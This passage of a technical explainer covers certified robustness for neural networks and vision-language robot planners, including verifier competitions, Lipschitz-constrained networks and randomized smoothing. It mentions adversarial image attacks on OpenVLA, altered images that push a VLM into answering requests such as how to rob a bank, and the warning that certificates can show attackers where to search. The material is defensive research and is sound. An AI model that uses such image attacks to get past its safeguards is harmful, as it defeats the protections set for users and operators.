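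Verification can take a very long time because k uncertain neurons may produce 2ᵏ cases, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. Good bounds make it unnecessary to check most of them. ACAS Xu, a standard set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 neurons per network. The first attempts to verify its 186 test properties took between seconds and days per property. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools settled all 186 in the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

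Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Brau and colleagues say this is why much current research aims at incomplete methods. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. Here the proposed solution is an altered image, and anyone can check it by running the network on it.

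A small construction shows why robustness is hard to prove from a network's weights. Take a logical condition such as "a or b or not c", with each variable equal to 0 or 1. The neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. A network can use one such neuron for each condition in a list and subtract their outputs from 1, so the result is 1 only if every condition holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also produce a 1, even when the conditions contradict each other, so a second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Proving that no input gives a first output of 1 and a second output of zero is then the same as proving that the conditions contradict each other. Deciding whether all the conditions in an arbitrary list can hold together is NP-complete.

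The theorem concerns the worst case over all ReLU networks, so a particular network may still have a quick proof. It also does not apply to verifiers that may answer "unknown". In the 2026 competition, four tools gave the right answer on all 100 networks built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. The theorem is a reason to doubt that any verifier will work reliably on every large network, but it does not show that a particular planner's image encoder is impossible to verify.

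### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition has measured progress in neural network verification since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports this year's rules and results. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. In 2026, the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, and an extended track had six more benchmarks.

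α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. It uses straight-line bounds with optimised slopes (the α in its name) and a technique for carrying the consequences of each split back into the bounds (the β). In 2026 it settled 94% of the main track's tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. Its developers produced it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

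The 94% figure covers very different tasks, many of them on networks with only a few inputs. The table shows the winner's 2026 results on benchmarks closer to a robot's vision system.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
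| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The indoor benchmark is the closest to the delivery robot's situation, since it tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. But the movements are on the scale of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. In the traffic-sign benchmark, where each pixel value could change by between 1 and 15 levels, no tool proved any network stable. Those networks store their weights as +1 or −1 to save energy, so the result may not apply to ordinary sign classifiers.

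VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network in the table, and it accepts frames the same size as the robot's. In 2025 the winner proved 17 of the 18 properties and found a counterexample to the other. In 2026 it proved all 18. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, but neither competition report gives the size of the permitted changes. The result shows that a verifier can process a network with 138 million parameters, but not how much robustness the proofs establish.

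The vision transformers matter more for planners, because VLMs use transformers to process both images and text. A transformer is a network built around attention, an operation that lets each part of the input draw information from every other part. The two competition models are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels and belong to one of ten classes. They classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which most transformers use, with batch normalisation, which is easy to bound because it multiplies by constants fixed after training. Layer normalisation divides each vector by the spread of its own entries, so the verifier would have to bound another nonlinear step.

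In each task, a verifier has 100 seconds to determine whether the answer stays the same when every pixel value may change by 1/255, the smallest possible step. The winner proved 125 of 200 in 2025 and 123 in 2026, so there was no visible progress on these tasks over the year. The designers had removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple method could verify, so the score of 123 out of 200 measures performance on cases of intermediate difficulty, not the certified accuracy of these models.

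A verifier can finish all 18 tasks on VGG-16 but fail on more than a third of those for a network nearly 2,000 times smaller, so the number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons a change to the input can push from negative to positive, and a change to a few pixels may leave the signs of nearly all neurons fixed. Another competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, uses networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more neurons whose sign is uncertain. The winner proved 96 of its properties, whereas a baseline tool that uses the line bounds but never splits proved 28. Attention adds a further difficulty because it multiplies values that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit products badly.

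### Can the proofs be trusted?

The 2026 results credit one tool, ACT, with proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. There are good reasons to doubt that all of these proofs are correct, and therefore that the benchmark is solved. ACT came tenth overall and gave wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The rules also penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images on which they could find one. They warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools. In 2025, another tool, NNV, initially received credit for 190 proofs out of 200 on a different image benchmark. The organisers counted 19 of those proofs as wrong after they allowed for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples.

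Rounding can undermine a guarantee even when the verification method is correct. Most verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but computers round after every operation, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. In 2026 the organisers fixed a single software environment for checking counterexamples, which makes the scoring reproducible but does not determine which machine's result is correct. A certificate for the exact network could fail on a robot's hardware for inputs very close to a decision boundary. Some researchers are developing verifiers that output proofs for a separate program to check, and the organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

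### From 76,000 parameters to seven billion

At a training session in January 2026, VNN-COMP's organisers cited VLA models as a reason for verification research, but that summer's benchmarks did not include one. OpenVLA has about seven billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 92,000 times as many as the larger competition transformer. At the 32-bit precision that verifiers commonly use, its weights alone would take up 28 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the competition's largest graphics card.

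Attention makes the comparison worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of image tiles. The larger competition transformer divides its image into 16 tiles, which makes 256 pairs. A 224 by 224 frame cut into tiles 16 pixels wide has 196 tiles, which makes 38,416 pairs for every attention head in every layer. The instruction's tokens add more pairs.

Verification time is another obstacle. At 100 seconds per frame, the limit for the small transformers, verifying the 1,200 decisions of a ten-minute delivery could take more than 33 hours. Verifying recorded frames beforehand would not help, because each new frame needs its own certificate.

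Even an infinitely fast verifier would not make OpenVLA robust, because verification only measures robustness, which has to come from training. Zhang and colleagues made nearly every run fail with changes of 4/255, so at that size a perfect verifier would often find a counterexample instead of a proof.

Certified training therefore includes bounds such as the intervals above in the training objective. The network learns to answer correctly and to keep its bounds tight, which makes it more robust and easier to verify. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and checked each on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with permitted changes of 2/255, the standard-width network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network trained for changes of 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of only 57.2%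 and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

A wider network trained for 2/255 had higher accuracy on unaltered images (85.4%) than the narrower one, but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, more than twice the share for the narrower network, though the wider network may well be robust on some of them. Scaling up can therefore make a network better at its task but harder to verify.

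### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Another approach uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which makes the proof simple enough to need no verifier. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For the three-pixel planner, L is 3 in ℓ2 distance, and dividing the score of 30 by L gives the certified radius of 10.

The same argument works for a network that gives each command a score. Suppose "stop" has the highest score, "forward" has the second highest, and the difference between them, the margin, is m. If the attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr. To close the margin most efficiently, the attacker lowers "stop" and raises "forward" by equal amounts. A movement of length Lr can change each of them by Lr/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2·Lr. The command cannot change as long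 as this is less than m, which gives the certified radius

r = m / (√2·L).

If the scores are 2.0 for "stop" and 0.6 for "forward" and L is 1, the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. The robot can calculate the radius for every frame with almost no extra computation, because the network already outputs the scores.

A useful bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant is hard to find. The product of the layers' constants is always a valid bound. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and for ReLU it is 1. But the product can be far too large. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the final addition can stretch them by another √2. The product is 2, although the network's true constant is 1. In a network with 30 layers that each have a constant of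 1.5, the product is about 190,000, so the certified radii are almost zero.

Designers avoid this by building every layer with a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. The weights are usually orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Preserving length also helps keep the bound tight, because a layer that shrank its input would waste some of the margin. Training then pushes the scores apart to make the margins large.

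Until recently, such networks were small and did badly on large image collections. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. Earlier methods let training change the weights freely and then converted them into orthogonal matrices, which is slow. LipNeXt's training procedure moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. It uses a quick approximation at each step and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

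The network must also combine information from different parts of the image. Image networks often use convolutions, which replace each pixel's value with a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly changes the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position left, right, up or down and leaves the others in place. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the features, and the nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some of them.

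### LipNeXt on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two ℓ2 radii, 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. The table compares the largest LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks.

| Model | Parameters | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
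| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt's improvement is large at radius 1. At 36/255, Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 percentage points, but their comparison leaves out the version of BRONet trained with extra generated images. LipNeXt beats that version by half a point, with 23 times as many parameters. However, LipNeXt was trained without the extra images, which improved its results on smaller datasets, so a fairer comparison might show a larger difference.

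Scaling still helps, but slowly. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and by 1.3 points at radius 1. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement.

The radii are small in practical terms. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels uses up the whole 36/255 radius. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 frame, the same distance changes each value by less than a tenth of a level. The radius of 1 is about a sixth of the distance that the 4/255 attacks on OpenVLA can move an image. The model trained for this larger radius is also 16 points less accurate on unaltered images than the one trained for 36/255. Choosing between four commands may be easier than choosing between 1,000 classes,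 so these accuracies do not predict how a robot would perform.

### The problem with attention

LipNeXt contains no attention because, according to Hu and colleagues, attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Brau and colleagues likewise say that every standard layer except attention has a finite Lipschitz constant.

Attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. A token's weight depends on the dot product of its vector and the vector of the token being updated (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The softmax function converts these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, giving exponentially more weight to larger products.

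Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with the values 0, 10 and −10. The first token's product with every token is zero, so each token has a weight of one third and the average is 0. If the first token rises to 0.1, the products become 0.01, 1 and −1, the weights become 25%, 66% and 9%, and the average rises to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the token. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, a change of 0.01 moves the average by about 57.5, an amplification of 5,750. In general, when the other two tokens are t and −t, attention amplifies a very small change by (1 + 2t²)/3. This factor grows without limit as t grows, so no single Lipschitz constant covers every input.

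An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so there is a fixed limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. But attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so how much it amplifies a change depends on how large those parts are.

This does not rule out certifying a VLM. Pixel values have a limited range, and normalisation layers limit the size of the vectors inside a trained model, so a finite constant exists for the inputs that can actually occur. But if each of 24 layers could amplify a change by 67, the value of the formula at t = 10, multiplying these factors would give a constant with 44 digits, and the certified radius would be practically zero. A verifier can get a tighter bound by examining one image at a time, as α,β-CROWN did for the 123 transformer tasks, but this again requires the heavy computation of verification.

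Designers can also change attention so that it has a usable Lipschitz constant, for instance by scaling every vector to length 1 before taking dot products, which keeps the products between −1 and 1. But this limits how strongly attention can concentrate on one place, and loosening the limit raises the constant. With 196 image tiles, no tile can receive more than about 3.7% of the weight, even if it contains the nurse and the others contain only wall. To give one tile 90% of the weight, the designer would have to multiply the products by at least 3.7, and the layer's sensitivity to changes in those products would rise by the same factor. Over 24 layers, that factor alone compounds to more than 10¹³.

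LipNeXt avoids the conflict by using shifts, which mix neighbouring positions the same way for every image. But a VLM needs to combine information according to content, for example to relate the word "people" in the instruction to whichever tiles show a person. Shifts could do this only indirectly, over many layers, and nobody has shown that they can do it well enough for a VLM. Hu and colleagues leave training on image-text pairs for future work.

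These designs are also hard to apply to existing VLMs, because developers build them from image encoders and language models that others have trained with ordinary attention and unconstrained weights. Forcing those weights to be orthogonal afterwards would change what the network computes, so developers would have to repeat much of the training. Replacing only the image encoder would limit how far the tile vectors can move, but the language model that processes them would still use ordinary attention.

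Researchers are still working on verifying transformers. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal from the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT. It is a step towards computing bounds for large GPT models. For now, a developer who wants a certificate for a large pretrained network usually has to treat it as a black box. Randomized smoothing does this by taking a majority vote of the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image.

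## What does voting over noisy copies of an image prove?

Randomized smoothing needs only the planner's outputs, so it works the same way on a network of any size or design. The hospital robot would make many copies of each camera frame, add different random noise to each copy, run the planner on all of them and obey the command with the most votes. A small change to the original frame barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift only a small share of the votes, however carefully an attacker chooses it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand.

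### The procedure

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that every pixel value receives its own random shift drawn from a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of a shift. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), Cohen and colleagues used values of σ such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. To certify one frame, the robot would go through four steps:

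1. Run the planner on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent command.
2. Run it on a new and much larger set of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100,000) and count the votes for that command.
3. From this count, calculate a number p that, with 99.9% confidence, is no larger than the command's true share of the votes over all possible noise.
4. If p is above one half, return the command with a certified ℓ2 radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

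Φ(z) is the fraction of the area under a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ converts that fraction back to z. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 84% certifies a radius of about 0.5, and a vote share of 97.7% certifies a radius of about 1.

The second step needs new copies because the winning command's lead in the first sample may be partly luck. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to the digital fingerprints that websites use to recognise known images, keeps the two samples separate for the same reason.

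### Why the radius holds

Suppose the planner answers "stop" on a share p of all noisy copies of a frame, and an attacker moves the frame by an ℓ2 distance r. All the noisy copies move with it. Nobody knows which noisy images the planner answers with "stop", so the proof must hold for the worst planner consistent with p.

Moving the cloud makes the images ahead of it more common and those behind it rarer. "Stop" therefore loses the most votes if the images furthest behind are the ones that produce it. The worst planner has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction, with "stop" on the near side and another command on the far side. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two probability distributions apart.

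For this planner, only the position along the attacker's direction matters, and the noise along any one direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the curve lies on the near side of the boundary, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original frame. The attack reduces that distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − r. As long as the result is above zero, more than half of the noisy copies still fall on the near side and "stop" still wins. Any other planner with the same p, including a VLM that chooses its words partly at random, keeps at least as many votes for "stop", so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) holds for it too.

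The three-pixel planner shows that the formula can be exact. Its boundary is flat, so smoothing gives a radius of 10 for any σ, the same as the earlier arithmetic, provided p is known exactly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for every two-way decision based on a weighted sum. They also prove that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius, because the worst planner with those shares fails just beyond R. A real network may still be robust well beyond R.

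### What a unanimous vote is worth

The best possible result is that all n copies produce "stop", which would happen with probability pⁿ if the true share were p. The usual way to calculate the lower bound on p is the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the p at which the observed result would have probability α, the accepted risk of error. For a unanimous vote, pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n). The table uses σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. Its last column spreads the radius evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour frame.

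| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Certified ℓ2 radius | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.5/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 0.8/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 1.1/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 | 1.3/255 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. The radius also shrinks when copies disagree. If 10 of 1,000 copies produce another command, the lower bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

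The risk α applies to each certificate. At 0.1% per frame, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong during a delivery with 1,200 decisions could be as high as 70%. Dividing α by 1,200 keeps the risk for the whole delivery at 0.1% and reduces the radius for 1,000 unanimous votes only from 1.23 to 1.10.

The size of the radius is a bigger problem. The certificate for 1,000 votes covers a change of 0.8/255 in every pixel value, less than one brightness level. An attack of 16/255, the size at which OpenVLA's success rate collapses, can move the frame by an ℓ2 distance of 24.3, about 20 times the certified radius. Certifying that distance with 1,000 unanimous votes would require a σ of about 9.9, so the typical noise would be about ten times the difference between black and full brightness. Certifying against an attack of 4/255 would still require a σ of about 2.5.

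### Accuracy under noise

More noise enlarges the radius but makes the frame harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers on noisy images and certified them on 500 ImageNet test photographs. The table shows the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
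| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, this 2019 classifier has a much higher certified accuracy than the largest LipNeXt model of 2026, which reaches 22.4%. But LipNeXt runs once per image, and its certificates have no risk of sampling error. Cohen and colleagues ran their network 100,000 times per image, which took 110 seconds on one graphics card.

Voting takes much less computation when no radius is calculated. With σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, the classifier needed 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of images, which fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause abstentions even within the certified radius, by changing an image so that the vote is nearly tied. The hospital would have to decide what the robot does when the classifier abstains. Stopping is the obvious choice, but it would let an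 attacker strand the robot.

### Why changes to every pixel are so hard to cover

Three groups proved in 2020 that other kinds of noise can increase ℓ∞ radii only by a limited amount. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument. It uses noise drawn independently for each of the d pixel values, and a classifier that adds up the values and compares the total with a threshold.

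If an attacker raises each of an image's d values by ε, their total rises by dε. Random shifts partly cancel out, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√d. The attacker's effect therefore grows faster than the noise as images get larger. For the robot's frame with σ = 0.5, that standard deviation is 194. Raising every value by only 0.8/255 moves the total by 478, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which is enough to overturn a vote with a 99.3% majority.

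This classifier is as fragile as the Gaussian certificate allows, and other noise would help little. Under the general bound of Kumar and colleagues, no independent, symmetric noise with σ = 0.5 can certify more than 2.8/255 on this frame from a vote share of 99.3%, which is less than the 4/255 used in attacks on OpenVLA.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove a related result without assuming independent noise. To certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier, smoothing needs noise whose variance (σ² in the Gaussian case) grows in proportion to d for 99% of the pixel values. They conclude that the usual method, certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d, is almost the best available.

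*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the most general of the three theorems, which lets the noise differ for every image. If a certificate uses only the probability of the winning answer, the largest useful ℓ∞ radius still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

High resolution does less damage than these theorems might suggest, because neighbouring pixels often show the same thing. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. If a picture has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double. The ℓ2 radius then doubles too, while the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. But for a 16/255 guarantee with a σ of 9.9, the planner would have to average blocks of 16 by 16 pixels to reduce the noise to about 0.6. In the resulting picture of 14 by 14 blocks, a nurse close to the camera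 might be recognisable, but the signal lamp on the fire door would be lost. Any other method that guaranteed an ℓ2 radius of 24.3 would also have to ignore the lamp's change from green to red, since that change lies well inside the radius.

The theorems limit only how much robustness a vote share can prove, so a planner may be more robust than its certificate shows. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) that the usual certificates are weak because they use too little information about the classifier. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with slightly wider noise than the classifiers normally use. The right answer became more likely for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which showed that the ordinary certificate understated the robustness of the vote.

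They also prove that certificates based on several kinds of noise can come as close as desired to the vote's true robustness, but in general the number of noise distributions needed grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier method that collects more information about the classifier was about 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing. The barrier is therefore now the amount of computation, at least until someone finds a faster method that works on large networks.

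### Denoisers

Developers do not normally train VLMs on heavily noisy images, and a planner that cannot recognise the corridor under noise will not produce a clear majority. Retraining a large VLM is expensive, so researchers first pass each copy through a denoiser, a smaller network that tries to remove the noise. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues used this method to certify classifiers that others had already trained, which Yang and colleagues describe as a first for smoothing. The proof treats the denoiser and the planner as one black box, so it remains valid when the denoiser makes mistakes, although they can shrink the majority.

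*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the image encoders used in VLMs. It adds a denoiser with about 10 million parameters before the encoder and a small correction network after it, and leaves the encoder unchanged. It certifies that the vector describing the attacked image keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the vector for the original image, which means the angle between them is at most 60 degrees. It doesn't certify the VLM's answer. The table gives the average certified ℓ2 radius over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

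| Encoder | σ = 0.25, alone | σ = 0.25, with added networks | σ = 0.5, alone | σ = 0.5, with added networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

The added networks help most at the higher noise level, where CLIP and EVA-CLIP do worse on their own than at the lower one. The radii remain small. The test photographs also came from the same 50 classes as the training images, so performance might be lower in a hospital corridor.

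The certificates also understate how well the encoders resist real attacks. With σ = 0.5, the certificate covered 0.8% of images for CLIP at a distance of 0.75. Yet the stronger of two attacks, with full access to all the networks, pushed the similarity below 0.5 for only 2% of images at a distance of 2, and for about 95% at a distance of 8.

A stable image vector does not guarantee a stable command. If a system picks the text description closest to the image vector, Xia and colleagues can calculate a radius within which its choice stays the same. But a VLM's language model processes the image through many nonlinear layers, so two vectors 60 degrees apart could lead it to different commands.

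### Sorting sentences into classes

Voting requires counting matching answers, but a planner that writes sentences can word the same plan in different ways. A literal count treats each wording as a different answer, so there may be no majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model that sorts the texts into classes before the count.

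They describe three versions of the sorter. It can label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted commands, or group answers that mean the same thing. The command version, which they did not test, suits the delivery robot well. Their example is a service robot with commands such as "base-forward", "base-stop" and "gripper-open", for which the sorter might only have to correct typing errors.

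Their experiments used the harmful/harmless version. The VLM was LLaVA 1.6, an open-weight model, and Google's Gemma 2 did the sorting. The team paired an image with requests that a safe model should refuse, such as asking how to rob a bank. Earlier research had shown that an altered image can make a VLM comply with such requests. They added noise to the image with σ = 0.5, kept the request unchanged and used up to 10,000 copies, with α = 0.001.

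With 100 copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and half the radius with 10,000, close to the 61% and 47% calculated for unanimous votes. Certified accuracy fell less, by around 10% compared with 1,000 copies and 15% compared with 10,000. One of the four requests plotted separately received no certificate because LLaVA's answers to the noisy copies were mostly harmful, and smoothing cannot fix a model that usually gives the wrong answer under noise.

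Even with unanimous votes, using 100 copies instead of 100,000 reduces the radius by 60%. Seferis and colleagues therefore understate the loss for the smallest samples when they conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough "with minimal loss". Their formula for the loss is still useful, because it lets a tester predict from a few dozen copies whether a full certification is worth running.

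The copies do not depend on one another, so a computer can process many at once. On four A100 graphics cards, processing up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds. At 38 seconds per decision, the computation for a ten-minute delivery would take almost 13 hours.

The published procedure also has a small statistical fault, because it uses the same noisy copies to choose the winning class and to estimate its share. With two classes, this can at most double the risk of a wrong certificate, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Choosing the winner from a separate sample would remove the problem.

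### Which system has the certificate?

The certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to the original VLM's output. If the hospital certifies "stop" by voting but the robot runs the planner once on the clean frame and acts on that answer, the guarantee does not cover it. Running the planner on a single noisy copy isn't covered either, because a command can win the vote with 60% while the planner gives a different command on four copies out of ten.

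In the LLaVA experiment, the certified output is the label "harmless" rather than an answer to the user, a limitation that Seferis and colleagues acknowledge. A content filter could use this label, but a planner would need the version that votes on commands.

### When the sorter makes mistakes

Seferis and colleagues allow for an imperfect sorter. If it mislabels a share ε of answers, and errors are equally likely in both directions, the share of votes it counts for the winning class is

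q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε,

where p is the true share. They prove that if q is above one half and ε is below one half, q never exceeds p. A certificate calculated from q is then safe even if nobody knows how often the sorter errs.

The assumption about direction is essential. Suppose the planner writes a text that means "stop" for 90% of noisy copies and one that means "forward" for the other 10%. With σ = 0.5 and enough copies to make sampling error negligible, the correct radius is 0.64. A sorter that misreads 9% of both kinds of text would count 82.8% for "stop" and certify a radius of 0.47, which is conservative. Now suppose the sorter recognises every "stop" text but reads nine out of ten "forward" texts as "stop", perhaps because of cautious wording ("continue slowly past the nurse"). It still misreads 9% of all texts, but it counts 99% for "stop" and the calculated radius is 1.16, nearly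 twice the correct one.

One-sided errors can even reverse the result. If 55% of the texts mean "forward" and the sorter misclassifies a fifth of those as "stop", it counts 56% for "stop" and certifies that command, although most of the texts mean "forward". One-sided errors seem likely in content moderation, because a subtly harmful answer is easier to misclassify than a plain refusal. Seferis and colleagues do not report how often Gemma erred in each direction.

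The repair is simple if someone can measure how often the sorter mistakes "forward" texts for "stop". If it does so for at most a share e of them, then p is at least (q − e)/(1 − e). With e at 5%, a count of 99% still proves a true share of at least 98.9%. The measurement would have to use texts like those the planner writes under heavy noise, which may be stranger than its normal output.

If the robot acts directly on the sorter's label, the certificate holds without any assumption about the sorter's errors. The theorem covers any black box, including a planner followed by a sorter, so the winning label cannot change within the radius calculated from q. The sorter's errors may still cause "stop" to win when it is the wrong command for the scene, but no robustness certificate establishes that a command is right.

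### Certifying an image that someone has already altered

The robot may receive an altered frame without detecting it. Suppose the correct command is "stop", but an attacker has altered the frame by an ℓ2 distance of 6, and all 1,000 noisy copies of the altered frame produce "forward". The robot then obtains a valid certificate with a radius of 1.23, which guarantees that no further change of up to 1.23 will make it stop.

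Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certified radius is a distance within which the answer does not change, and that this answer may already be the one the attacker wanted. They therefore criticise the common description of the radius as the distance within which no attack exists. Their example is a classifier that has learned nothing and always outputs the same class with a probability of 0.75, yet certifies every image.

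The certificate is still useful if the attacker's limit is known from another source. If the received frame has a certified radius of 1.23 and the attacker can move a frame by at most 1, the original lies within that radius and would have produced the same command. If the attacker can move the frame by 6, the original may lie outside the radius, where the certificate does not apply. The hospital therefore has to justify the limit on the attacker separately, for example by showing that nobody can reach the connection between camera and planner.

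Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend giving access only to trusted users. They consider the absence of a certificate the only information an operator can rely on. This is too pessimistic when there is good reason to assume a limit on the attacker, but it is fair for a robot whose cameras face a public corridor.

### Faster and tighter certificates

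Recent work tries to get a larger radius from each vote or the same radius from fewer votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gets a larger radius partly by accounting for how quickly the classifier's output can change near the image, a kind of information that the 2020 theorems leave out. It also divides the classes in a way that gives better confidence intervals.

A system can save samples by stopping as soon as the estimate is stable, using fewer copies for easy images, or reusing results from a related classifier. *RRISE* (2026) reviews these approaches and proposes replacing most of the sampling with a surrogate that estimates the radius. This could make the calculation fast enough for a robot, but the estimated radius is a certificate only if someone also proves a limit on the surrogate's error.

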